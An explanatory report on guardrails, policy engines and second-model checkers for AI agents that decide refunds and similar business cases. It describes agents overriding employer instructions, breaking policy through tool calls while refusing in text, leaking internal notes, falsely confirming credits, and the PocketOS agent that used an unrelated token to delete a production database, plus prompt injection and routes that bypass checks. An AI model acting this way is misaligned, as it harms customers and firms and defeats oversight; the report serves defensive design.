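# Guardrails and exception handling for AI systems that make business decisions

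## How businesses automate decisions, and where guardrails fit

Automated decision-making in business means that software decides individual cases that an employee would once have decided, such as whether to pay a refund or an insurance claim, grant a loan, or change a setting on a company computer. Firms have done this for decades with written rules and statistical scores. They now also use AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in steps by calling other software. An agent can read a customer's complaint, look up the order and send the money back within seconds, and often nobody reviews the decision before it takes effect. Guardrails are checks that a firm puts around such a system to stop certain actions before they happen, and exception handling is a defined process for cases the software should not finish by itself.

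### Rules, scores and agents

A written rule is the simplest form of automated decision. A retailer might program its refund software to pay if the customer sends the item back within 30 days of ordering and to refuse otherwise. The software then treats similar cases the same way, and anyone who reads the rule can predict the result. If the rule or the data is wrong, the software repeats the error in every case of the same type. It refuses a refund to a customer whose parcel sat in a depot for five weeks, and to everyone else whose parcel arrives too late, until somebody rewrites the rule. Such errors can cause widespread harm, as they did when Australia's social security agency, Centrelink, automated how it detected and collected debts in a scheme known as Robodebt and wrongly pursued many people for money.

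Statistical scoring replaces part of the rule with a pattern from past cases. For example, analysts fit a model to two years of refund claims, the model gives each new claim a probability of fraud, and the firm refuses claims at or above a chosen cut-off. A score can combine dozens of facts, too many to sensibly write into a rule. But the pattern may be one that nobody chose or would defend. If staff used to refuse customers from certain postcodes, a model fitted to their decisions will tend to do the same. The pattern also goes out of date as customers and fraudsters change their habits. Even when the probabilities are accurate, the firm will refuse some honest customers. If the cut-off is 70% and 100 claims score exactly that, the firm refuses all of them, although about 30 are honest.

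Rules and scoring models both pick from a short list of outcomes, typically pay, refuse or pass to a person. An agent puts together its own actions from tool calls, each a single request to a piece of software, such as "refund $40 on order 1182". It chooses which tool to call, in what order and with what values, so it can refund the wrong order, refund the right order twice, or send the money to the wrong card. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates erroneous actions from unauthorised ones, in which the agent steps outside its permitted scope, for instance by skipping an approval that company policy requires. A scoring model makes many erroneous decisions, but it cannot take an unauthorised action.

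An agent that has the right facts can still misuse them or break the firm's policy. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) describes customer-service agents that fetch the correct order record but act on a stale or garbled version several messages later, because the record sits far back in a long conversation. Other tool calls are correct in form but violate policy, such as a return on an order that is still in transit. The paper also reports consistency on 114 simulated retail tasks, each attempted four times. In a standard set-up, the model Kimi K2.5 succeeded in 57.5% of attempts but got only 24.6% of the tasks right all four times; for GLM-5 the figures were 61.0% and 26.3%. A rule gives the same answer to the same case every time, and so does a scoring model until someone refits it, but these agents' results varied even with the model's randomness setting at zero. Another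 language model played the customer, so the conversations presumably differed somewhat between attempts. A failed task also need not mean a wrong payment, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

An agent can also disregard its employer's instructions. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces a support agent's reply to a customer on an $899-a-month plan who wanted a refund for a feature that did not work. The agent's instructions required it to follow a retention script, which offered the customer alternatives before any refund. The agent judged that the script's wording looked like a prompt injection (text that an outsider plants to hijack a model), skipped it, and told the customer so. It still kept to its $500 refund limit, opening a ticket for the billing team and logging the interaction. Its decision to skip the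 script is understandable, but the firm cannot tell in advance which instruction an agent will drop.

Agents that keep notes from earlier cases can make policy that no employee wrote or approved. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark on agent memory, includes scenarios in which an agent remembers full refunds for lost parcels and extends them to customers who signed for the goods. In another, an agent turns a forum post about dishonest customers into a standing procedure to decline every refund-only request from accounts with a return rate above 15%. These are test scenarios, not real incidents.

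### Straight-through processing

Firms accept these risks because they save a great deal when a case runs from start to finish with no person handling it. This is called straight-through processing (STP). The idea comes from finance, where PropertyCasualty360 (2017), an insurance trade publication, dates it to the 1990s. In O'Reilly's *Straight-Through-Processing*, a textbook chapter on the securities industry, the first principle is that a firm enters each transaction only once, so that nobody retypes it from one system into the next. The SEC, the US federal securities regulator, now requires the central services that match trades to have policies that facilitate STP and to report their progress every year.

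Insurers then adopted STP for claims, and in 2017 the start-up Lemonade processed one claim in three seconds. Gallagher Bassett's *How Straight Through Processing Makes the Insurance Industry More Efficient*, from a claims-handling company, gives the usual reasons: faster settlement, lower overhead and less human error. IBM's *What is straight-through processing?* adds that a firm can handle more volume and gets an auditable trail of documents. Both companies have a commercial interest in STP, though the cost argument hardly depends on their word. Both also allow for partial automation, since Gallagher Bassett has people handle complicated claims with serious injuries, and IBM describes an STP rate, the percentage of a process that runs automatically.

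Refund requests used to be poorly suited to straight-through processing (STP). Customers explain what went wrong in their own words, and rules and scores can't be applied until someone turns the explanation into form fields. A language model can read the explanation directly, which makes STP possible for a large class of cases.

Estimates of how many firms use AI agents depend on what the survey asks. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people conducted for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. At companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents said their company was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%. These figures cover all types of agents, and respondents in retail and consumer goods most often reported agents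 in marketing and sales. Salesforce, which sells customer-service agents, surveyed 3,075 service professionals in March and April 2026 and found that 66% of customer service organisations use agentic AI, up from 39% in 2025. The two surveys may well be compatible, because "using" agents is a weaker condition than "scaling" them and Salesforce's respondents all work in the field where agents fit best. A more telling figure, from Salesforce's full survey report, *State of Service*, is that 40% of case resolutions involving AI are now completed without human involvement.

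### A refund desk in numbers

The example from here on is an invented retailer that receives 10,000 refund requests in a ten-hour day. An agent reads each claim and looks up the order. It passes about 8% of cases to a person and pays or refuses the rest.

| | Per day | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Refund requests | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Settled automatically | 9,200 | 920 |
| Passed to a person | 800 | 80 |

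A human review costs $5, and a wrong automatic decision costs $50 on average, whether the retailer pays a false claim or loses a customer by refusing an honest one.

The desk has an STP rate of 92%, counted by cases. Reviewing every request would cost $50,000 a day, while reviewing only the other 800 costs $4,000. Errors among the 9,200 unreviewed decisions reduce that saving. Each percentage point of error means 92 wrong decisions and costs $4,600 a day, slightly more than the whole review budget. The $50 cost per error is an average that could include many $20 mistakes and an occasional $5,000 one. A firm that looks only at its error rate can't distinguish small mistakes from large ones.

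The 8% depends on the escalation threshold, which firms can change. The agent must pass on any case where its probability of being right falls below that threshold. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) mention the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, which can adjust the thresholds for its customer-service agents when staff are short.

### Guardrails, exceptions and accountability

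A guardrail is a check outside the deciding model that can allow, block, change or hold an action. For example, payment software can reject every refund request over $500, whatever the agent decides. Putting that limit in the agent's instructions doesn't count as a guardrail, because the agent that ignored its retention script could ignore the limit too.

An exception is a case that the automated process should not, or cannot, finish by itself. Examples are a refund too large for the agent to settle alone and any refund that comes up while the order database is down. The exception flow specifies who or what receives such a case, by when, and how it ends. Escalation, which means handing a case to a person or system with more authority, is only one possible step in that flow. When the database is down, it usually makes more sense to wait and try again.

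Accountability is the duty of a particular person or firm to explain a decision and put it right. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do, but it concedes that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. At the refund desk, somebody has to answer for 9,200 decisions a day that they never saw. Apart from any legal duties, the retailer therefore needs a decision owner, a named person who answers for this class of decisions, and records good enough for that person to work from.

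### Limits on actions and filters on text

An agent produces tool calls and messages. Limits on actions check the details of a tool call, such as which order a refund is for, how much it is and whose card it goes to. Text filters check the wording of what goes into or comes out of the model for problems such as abuse, personal data or attempts at manipulation.

A filter that examines only a model's written reply can miss forbidden actions that the model takes through tools. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six leading models requests for forbidden actions in regulated fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. Every model sometimes declined in its written reply while carrying out the forbidden action through tool calls. In one example, the model told the user that it had to follow data protection protocols, but in the same exchange it queried and exported the protected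 clinical data. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that models that comply fully with safety rules in text-only tests can turn to high-risk behaviour once they have tools.

Running the text filter on the tool call does not solve the problem either. *AgentTrust* (2026) objects that Llama Guard, a family of small models that classify text as safe or harmful, classifies a command that erases a computer's files based on the surrounding words rather than on the fact that the deletion is irreversible. *AgentTrust* presents its own tool, so its comparison may be biased, but the objection also applies to refunds, since "Refund $4,000 on order 1182" contains no offensive language for a filter to detect.

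Limits on an agent's actions can also fail to stop it from revealing confidential information. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a refund agent whose planning notes included a reminder not to reveal the shop's internal flags on a customer. The agent then told the customer that her profile showed internal notes with concerns about past refund behaviour. A payment limit would not have stopped this message, because it moved no money.

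False promises are even harder to catch. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a refund-desk task in which a user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but the agent has no tool that can issue one. A wrong reply confirms the credit anyway. In another task, a wrong reply claims that the agent has passed the request to Finance, when no such approval route exists. An ordinary text filter lets such messages through because they are polite and contain no private data, and an action limit misses them because there is no tool call to check. To catch them, the firm has to compare each message's claims with the log of the agent's actions.

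### One refund from request to review

For example, a customer writes that the $40 blender in order 1182 arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The agent reads the message, fetches the order and finds that it was delivered four days ago and that the customer paid $40 by card. It then proposes a tool call to refund $40 on order 1182 to that card, but no money has moved yet.

The guardrail intercepts the proposal and compares it with the retailer's records. Uddin and colleagues wrote typical retail checks, which require that the order belong to the logged-in customer, that a return concern a delivered order, and that the refund go to a payment method on record. Their system checks only calls that change something, so the agent can look up orders freely. The retailer would also cap the refund amount and check for an earlier refund on the same order. The blender refund passes, the payment system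 sends $40, and the agent tells the customer.

If the order had been for a $900 espresso machine, the amount would have exceeded the ceiling and the call would have been held. It would then have been one of the 80 exceptions an hour that go to people. The exception flow must specify which queue receives the case, the deadline for a decision, and what happens if nobody meets it. Without those rules, the agent's assurance that a colleague will look into it is as unreliable as the referral to Finance. The reviewer sees the claim, the order and the reason for the hold, then pays, refuses or asks for a photograph.

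Either way, the software writes a decision record that lists the inputs, the versions of the model and the rules, the checks the action passed, the action, and the name of anyone who approved it. For the 9,200 automatic decisions, this record is the only evidence a later reviewer has. Some errors become visible only during that review. An employee checking a sample of last month's refunds may notice that one customer reported a cracked blender every week, though each refund passed every check on its own. The decision owner can then tighten the limit, try to reclaim the money, and search the records for other customers with the same pattern.

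## Fixed rules that check each action before it happens

The guardrail that allowed the blender refund is an ordinary program with no language model. Engineers call such a program a policy engine and its rules a policy. It applies its rules predictably, but it covers only the cases somebody thought to write a rule for, and only actions that pass through it.

### From proposal to verdict

A language model cannot move money by itself. It produces text, and other software turns that text into a call to the payment system. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud-computing company, AWS, places the check at that handover, outside both the agent and the tool. The policy engine intercepts the proposed call and holds it while looking up the facts.

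Those facts have to come from the retailer's own systems. The login session identifies the customer, and the order database supplies the price paid and any earlier refunds. The agent supplies only the proposed order, refund amount and card. If it adds that a manager has already agreed, the engine ignores that claim. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system for tool-using agents that applies this approach strictly. In that system, text that a tool returns never counts as evidence, and a customer's confirmation counts once, for the exact action the customer saw.

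The engine then evaluates its rules and returns a verdict: allow, deny, change or escalate. It might change a call by replacing the card the agent named with the card that paid for the order. If two rules give different verdicts, the stricter verdict should apply.

The system needs a separate rule for missing facts. If the order database is down and the software reads the blank answer as "no earlier refunds", a rule against double refunds will let every double refund through. LeanGuard instead treats a missing or malformed value as an error and blocks any call while a relevant rule is in error, an approach known as failing closed.

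### Three rules and two requests

In pseudocode, the refund agent's policy could look like this:

```
before refund(order, amount):

  rule 1   if order.customer is not session.customer   -> DENY
  rule 2   if order.refunded + amount > order.paid     -> DENY
  rule 3   if order.refunded + amount > 500            -> ESCALATE

  if any of these facts is missing                     -> ESCALATE
  otherwise                                            -> ALLOW

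before any other action that changes data              -> DENY
```

Two requests arrive, one for the $40 blender and one for a $900 espresso machine. The retailer refunded $450 of the espresso machine's price yesterday, and the agent now proposes to refund the remaining $450.

| | Blender | Espresso machine |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed refund | $40 | $450 |
| Price paid | $40 | $900 |
| Already refunded | $0 | $450 |
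| Rule 1: customer's own order | Pass | Pass |
| Rule 2: total within price paid | Pass ($40 of $40) | Pass ($900 of $900) |
| Rule 3: total at most $500 | Pass ($40) | Fail ($900) |
| Verdict | Allow | Escalate |

Rule 3 counts earlier refunds because otherwise two payments of $450 would get past a $500 limit. This could happen without anyone intending it, for example if a customer accepts a refund of half the price for a fault and then asks for another refund when the machine fails completely.

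If the agent sends the blender refund a second time, rule 2 denies it, since $80 is more than $40. That works only if the database already shows the first refund, which it may not if the payment system is slow. Sankar and colleagues solve this problem by recording a reservation before the payment runs. The reservation stays in place as long as the outcome is unknown, so the agent cannot simply try again.

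### Why an instruction in the prompt is weaker

Writing the three rules into the agent's prompt instead would make forbidden refunds less likely, but it would not rule them out. A model receives its instructions, the customer's message and any retrieved documents as one stream of text, and AWS points out that models do not robustly separate commands from data. A customer can therefore write something that the model treats as an instruction. Rule 2 takes two amounts from the order database and one from the proposal, so no wording in the customer's message can alter the sum.

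LeanGuard's tests give some idea of how often agents break a policy that is in their prompt. The tests use τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company and gives each agent the company's policy in plain language. Sankar and colleagues ran five versions of the language model Qwen through a total of 1,390 conversations without a guard. In 28 of them, or 2%, the agent took at least one action that the policy forbade. At 10,000 requests a day, that rate would mean 200 such conversations. The models were small, but even the largest broke the policy in 3 of its 278 conversations.

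An enforced rule becomes only an instruction if the agent can edit it. An agent that is refused halfway through a task may treat the limit as a problem to fix, and it can change the $500 figure if that figure is in a settings file it can write to. The data that the rules check needs the same protection, because an agent that can change the recorded price paid on an order can get any refund past rule 2. In LeanGuard, the agent never writes rules or approval records. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) freezes its rules before the agent starts work. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a commercial version of the same separation, in which security staff can change the rules without changing the agent's code.

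### Narrow permissions, and the PocketOS deletion

A policy engine decides whether each call may go ahead. The agent's credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, determine what it could do if a call got around the engine. In April 2026, an overly broad credential allowed an agent to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides reservation and payment software to car-rental firms.

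The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. With one call to Railway, the company's hosting provider, it erased the database and all the backups stored at the same level. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates this to 24 April, which was a Friday, though some reports give "Friday, April 25".

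The agent had been doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, searched the company's code, and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. The company had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also be used to delete live data. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* adds that the company had not realised this.

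According to Crane's post, the agent afterwards listed the safety rules it had violated. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, and The Verge warns that some details of the story rest on the chatbot's word. Crane also has an interest in blaming the two vendors. But the deletion shows that the token allowed it, regardless of why the agent acted. The data was eventually recovered, and ThreatCluster's *AI Agent Deletes PocketOS Database in Seconds Due to Misconfigured API Token*, which summarises reporting by The Register, states that Railway has since patched its interface.

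A token that worked only for domains would have prevented the deletion. The refund agent's credential should likewise allow it only to issue refunds, not to change prices, export customer lists or open other accounts. Better still, the payment software can hold the credential, so that the agent has no token to find or misuse.

The agent should also start with no permissions. If the retailer lists only forbidden actions, the agent can use every new tool until somebody adds it to the list. AWS's gateway instead blocks everything that no rule permits. It also leaves tools off the agent's list if the rules would always deny them.

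Default denial can block legitimate work when the job requires changes. Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard on DTap, a collection of attacks on agents, allowing the agents to read records but not alter them. The success rate of attacks made through the user's own request fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom tasks, which rarely needed changes, the attack success rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while the success rate on ordinary tasks stayed at about 75%.

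### How four systems write and apply rules

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives every rule a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action, or send the model back to reconsider. That last response leaves the decision with the model, so it does not set a hard limit.

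LeanGuard's rules can also refer to earlier events, for example by requiring the agent to look up an order's status before changing it. The rules are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and LeanGuard includes a proof that the checking program's verdicts always match the rules' formal meaning. This rules out bugs where the program misapplies a rule, but it does not show that the firm wrote the right rules.

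ActGov deals with prompt injection hidden in emails, web pages and other material that an agent reads. Its rules depend on where each part of a tool call came from, such as whether a payee's account number appeared in the user's request or in an incoming email. A language model drafts the rules from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and recorded attacks. The logic solver Z3 then searches for any combination of facts in which the draft would permit a listed prohibited outcome, and people review the rules that pass. The rules are fixed at run time, but a language model still fills in some of the facts they use, including where parts of a call came from, so a mistake there can lead to a wrong verdict.

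AWS sells a policy engine called AgentCore Policy, whose rules are written in Cedar, a language AWS designed for access decisions. Any matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule, and the order of the rules makes no difference. A rule can use the inputs to the tool call and the labels on the user's login token, which the model cannot alter because the login system issues it. According to AWS's technical documentation, a rule can't use any other information about the request. This is awkward for a refund desk, because rule 3 needs the amount already refunded, and rule 2 needs both that amount and the price paid. The agent would have to include these figures in its call, and the retailer would have to trust them.

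The retailer could do that lookup inside the refund tool or in custom code that runs before each call, which AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors* describes. AWS has also added a separate language for restrictions that span several calls. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists limits on frequency, required sequences and cumulative effects among its uses.

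### What the tests found

The three research systems aim at different dangers, so their results do not rank them.

| System and test | Harm without rules | Harm with rules | Ordinary tasks completed | Delay per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household-robot tasks | Up to 79% of hazardous tasks carried out, depending on the hazard | None | 58.6%, down to 54.3% | About 1 ms |
| ActGov, AgentDyn attacks, four models | 3.6% to 11.1% of attacks succeeded | 0.4% to 0.7% | Down by 0 to 17 points | No figure given |
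| LeanGuard, τ²-bench, five models | At least 33 forbidden calls took effect | None | 72.7%, down to 70.9% | No figure given |

AgentSpec also tests its rules on an agent that writes and runs computer code, using 750 requests to do something risky. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases. In 58 of those, the code did not contain the fault that the request had asked for. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364, or 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged about one in six harmless. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks that the test covered, so the result shows how well rules catch risks that somebody has already described.

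ActGov's comparison with four other defences looks very favourable. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of long tasks that change as the agent works, agents using two of the other defences completed no ordinary tasks, and agents using the other two completed between 3% and 30%. However, Zhang and colleagues adapted at least one of these defences themselves, and they developed ActGov's rules on half of AgentDyn's attack cases. ActGov's effect on ordinary tasks depended heavily on the model. Qwen3.6-flash completed 66.7% of them with or without ActGov, but DeepSeek-v4-pro dropped from 76.7% to 60.0% with it.

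LeanGuard was certain to score zero violations, because the researchers counted violations with the same rules that the guard enforced. They therefore also asked a language model to look for breaches of the original written policy. It flagged 6.5% of conversations when the guard was used and 9.7% when it wasn't. The language model made mistakes and was also one of the models being tested, but it is plausible that the guard reduced breaches.

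The message an agent receives after a refusal also seems to matter. Task success fell by 1.8 points, which could be chance, when LeanGuard reported which rule had failed and gave a hint, and by 3.8 points when it reported only that the call had not run. Almost all the loss came from the retail tasks, where success dropped from 73.9% to 66.0% even with the hints. An over-strict rule may explain part of this, since LeanGuard allowed only one modification per order, a limit the shop's policy did not require.

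The refund desk's costs help show when this trade-off is worthwhile. In every 100 conversations, the guard prevents about 2 with a forbidden action, which saves $100 if each would have cost $50. It also loses between 1.8 and 3.8 tasks. If those cases go to a person at $5 each, the loss is $9 to $19, far less than the guard saves. If the agent instead turns away honest customers at $50 each, the loss is $90 to $190, and the guard may cost more than it saves. This estimate is rough because not every forbidden action is a wrong payment, but it suggests that what happens after a denial matters about as much as the rule itself.

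Checking each action adds little delay. AgentSpec's checks take 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the agents it guards run for 10 to 25 seconds. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) reports a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds for a prototype that checks each proposed action against the real state of a cloud system.

Some gates block an action only a limited number of times. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes one, JevAct, that combines code checks with a second model's answers to yes/no questions. It sends a doubtful action back to the agent with an explanation, but after two revisions it carries out the next proposal unchecked. JevAct raised the share of τ²-bench telecom tasks solved in all three attempts by an average of 16.9 percentage points across eight models, although results on airline tasks were mixed. A retailer could not use it to enforce a spending limit, because an agent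 that kept proposing a $4,000 refund would get it on the third try.

### Turning a written policy into rules

Most policies start as prose that someone has to translate into code. In AgentCore, an administrator can describe a rule in English, and a language model drafts the Cedar code. Software then checks that the draft refers to real tools and inputs, and converts it into a mathematical formula to search for logical faults. One faulty draft in AWS's post can never permit anything because it requires a customer to be in the Gold and Platinum tiers at once, when the writer meant either tier.

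The same analysis can compare an old rule with a new one, which helps when a change does something other than what it seems to do. In another of AWS's examples, a discount rule excludes limited-edition goods, and an administrator narrows the exclusion to orders of more than 200 units. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the extra condition seems to make the rule stricter.

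None of this catches a sensible rule that differs from what the firm meant. An April 2026 copy of AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains an example. In the text, refunds are "limited to $500 or less", but the code requires an amount below 500, so the engine refuses a refund of exactly $500. Because the code is valid and free of contradictions, someone has to compare it with the prose, or test it with refunds of $499.99, $500 and $500.01, to find the mismatch.

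Vague policies produce larger errors. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's model o1 to write AgentSpec rules after seeing a tenth of the test cases, and its rules caught 87% of the risky code in the rest. Many of the misses came from copying the examples too closely. For example, when the policy was to protect critical configuration files, the model's rules protected only the files named in the examples. In the robot tests, a guideline against pouring liquids "to prevent unsafe results" became a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant. A speed limit for fog and rain became a rule that applied only in the fast lane.

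A check can also go wrong by treating a question nobody asked as if the answer were no. In *Think Before You Act*, the compiler turned a troubleshooting step into a check that counted as settled if the customer was not travelling, so it also counted as settled when nobody had asked about travel. The researchers had to tell the compiler not to rule out a condition that nobody had discussed. A rule to refund opened goods "unless the customer has used them" would fail in the same way, by allowing a refund when nobody had asked whether the customer had used them.

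The format of a price can cause false refusals. Of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped on τ²-bench, 72 broke no rule and were stopped because the software connecting the guard to the shop mishandled the precision of a price. Cedar avoids floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, but its decimals are limited to four places, according to AWS's *Limitations*.

A set of fixed rules can be short. LeanGuard covers 43 tools across the three companies with 45 rules in 583 lines. A language model drafted the rules and the researchers corrected them by hand, but they formalised only the parts of each policy that a check on tool calls can enforce.

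### What a check can enforce in principle

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a program that watches another program's actions, and can only stop it, can enforce only safety properties. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. More exactly, a policy is the set of all action sequences it allows. It is a safety property if every sequence outside the set begins with some finite series of actions that no later actions can turn into an allowed sequence.

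*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts this to agents whose actions cannot be undone. In Ray's model, enforcing a policy means blocking every violation and never blocking an action in a sequence that complies. He proves that a gate can do this for exactly those safety properties whose acceptable histories it has the memory to recognise. Before each action, the gate checks whether allowing it would irreversibly violate the policy, and blocks it if so. A gate can enforce a daily cap on transfers to one recipient, because it can keep a running total. It can also enforce a rule that the agent must send nothing after the user withdraws permission.

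A gate that checks each action before it happens cannot enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". When the agent proposes a payment, it has not yet broken the rule. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate cannot take the money back. If the gate blocks it, somebody might have confirmed the payment a minute later. A deadline would make a missing confirmation detectable, but the gate still could not make one arrive. The firm can sometimes require confirmation before payment instead, which a gate can enforce. It cannot do that with "every valid claim is eventually refunded", because the agent breaks that rule by doing nothing, so the gate has no action to block.

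Ray's guarantee also assumes that the facts are right. Checking whether an amount exceeds $500 takes only arithmetic, but deciding whether an email contains personal information takes judgement, and any person or program making that judgement will sometimes miss a violation or block an innocent message. Beyond a certain point, reducing misses without better information increases false blocks. The refund desk's rules can guarantee that no more than $40 goes back to the customer who placed the order, but they can't guarantee that the blender was cracked, because no database field records that.

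AWS offers a mode that records what the rules would have decided without enforcing them, which is a good way to find rules that block too much. But Ray shows that you can't always predict how well a gate will work from records of an agent running without one, because blocking an action changes what the agent does next. The agent might ask the customer for a missing detail, give up, or try another way to get the same result.

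### Actions that never reach the check

LeanGuard and ActGov assume that every action with consequences passes through the check. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) examines that assumption for a range of real products. It lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and works out which of them a check would cover from each of several positions. Five routes bypass every check outside the kernel, the core of the operating system that handles all file and network operations. For example, an agent can write directly to a file, schedule a job for later, or start a background process that keeps running after the approved call has ended.

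They then replayed 15 scripted actions through real agent software while a separate sensor recorded kernel activity. With the agent's own permission system and a gateway both switched on, all seven tool calls went through a check. The other eight actions, including network connections, file writes and access to credentials, took effect without one. The script covered only four of the 15 routes, and the researchers chose the actions, so 8 out of 15 is not an estimate of how often agents bypass checks in practice.

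PocketOS is probably an example of the same gap. An agent that finds a token in a file and calls the hosting provider directly may bypass the gateway in front of its approved tools, so a rule there against deleting databases would not have blocked the call.

Checks inside the kernel cover more routes in theory, but ActPlane, the one that Toyoda and colleagues tested, missed all seven tool calls and one network action. A kernel check can record that a program opened a file or contacted an address, but not that the agent was refunding $450 on an espresso machine. For a refund agent, removing the routes around the gateway is simpler. The agent needs no command line or file access, and the retailer can block every network connection except the one to the gateway. In the tests, a block of that kind prevented the direct network actions.

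### Are fixed rules too brittle?

Critics of fixed rules argue that agents are useful because they cope with situations nobody planned for, and that a list of rules will either obstruct them or fall out of date. ActGov's own results support this criticism. On the AgentDyn benchmark, DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 60% of ordinary tasks with rules made for that benchmark, but only 10% when Zhang and colleagues applied unchanged the rules they had developed on an older benchmark, AgentDojo. When they applied the AgentDyn rules to AgentDojo, success fell from 75.5% to 22.4%.

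Still, the rules failed in the safer direction, since no attack succeeded in either case. Some rules also last much longer than others. ActGov's rules depend on particular tools and kinds of task, which differ between the two benchmarks. By contrast, a rule that refunds cannot exceed the price paid applies however customers phrase their complaints and whatever the shop sells. It would need rewriting only if the retailer changed how it handles money, for instance by adding compensation on top of the price. The agent can still investigate and choose among permitted actions.

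These replies work for a short list of rules about ownership, amounts and destinations. They work less well for long policies meant to cover whole conversations, and explaining each refusal to the agent only partly makes up for that. In LeanGuard's tests, explanations raised the share of blocked actions that the agent later completed properly from 5.5% to 9.1%.

A rule that fails by being too cautious also costs money. If out-of-date rules held half of the refund desk's requests, people would have to handle about 5,000 cases a day, which would cost $25,000 instead of $4,000. The retailer should therefore count how often each rule fires and, when the count jumps, check both the rule and the customers.

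## Using a second AI model to check actions

A fixed rule needs an exact condition, and some policies, such as "do only what the customer asked" and "do not share confidential data", don't have one. If the customer with the cracked $40 blender asks for a replacement and the agent refunds the $40 instead, all three of the retailer's rules allow the payment. To notice the mistake, someone has to compare her message with the action. Employees could apply both policies, but paying them to check every decision would cancel the savings from automation. Some firms therefore have a second language model read each proposed action and decide whether it may go ahead.

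*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a second model that checks the actions of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The checker "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", meaning that it can apply a policy that nobody could turn into a formula, but it guarantees nothing. Testers misled it into approving some commands. OpenAI uses a separate model because an agent trained to finish tasks may treat an approval step as another obstacle, whereas the checker only has to decide whether a single action should run.

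Most published evidence comes from programming agents, and the best-documented checker is auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code. A refund agent has fewer tools and more uniform tasks, so error rates could be quite different.

### What the checking model reads

Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software first removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the checker to approve an action, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed. It also removes tool results, because a web page or file may contain planted instructions.

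Anthropic also tried giving the checker different information. Adding the explanations and tool results made it worse at spotting overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. When the checker received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Removing tool results can hide information the checker needs. If a tool call cancels a computing job by its number, the number alone doesn't show whose job it is. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as checkers. Even with explicit instructions about whose jobs the agent could cancel, they approved 60% of the forbidden cancellations, compared with 4% when they could also read the tool results. A refund checker has the same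 problem, since "refund $40 on order 1182" doesn't show what the order contains. The retailer can give the checker the item, price and delivery date from its own database, which outsiders can't write to.

Anthropic gives the checker some fixed instructions and some that each company can adapt. Under the fixed instructions, the checker must judge an action by its real effect and treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. In the adaptable instructions, the company specifies which systems it trusts, what to block and which exceptions to make.

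The checker works in two passes. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second pass reasons through the same material before deciding.

### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the product's documentation, each action goes through a fixed order, and the first step that applies settles it:

1. Fixed rules set by the user or the company allow the action, deny it or ask a person.
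2. Claude Code approves actions that only read data, and most edits to files in the project folder.
3. The checking model decides everything else.

Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one that lets the agent run any Python program, because the most damaging commands would otherwise bypass the checker.

Anthropic's configuration guide also sets an order of priority for the model's instructions. Hard denials apply whatever the user says. Ordinary denials don't apply if the action is a listed exception or the user asks for that exact action. For example, a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history of a project's code, but a direct request to overwrite it does.

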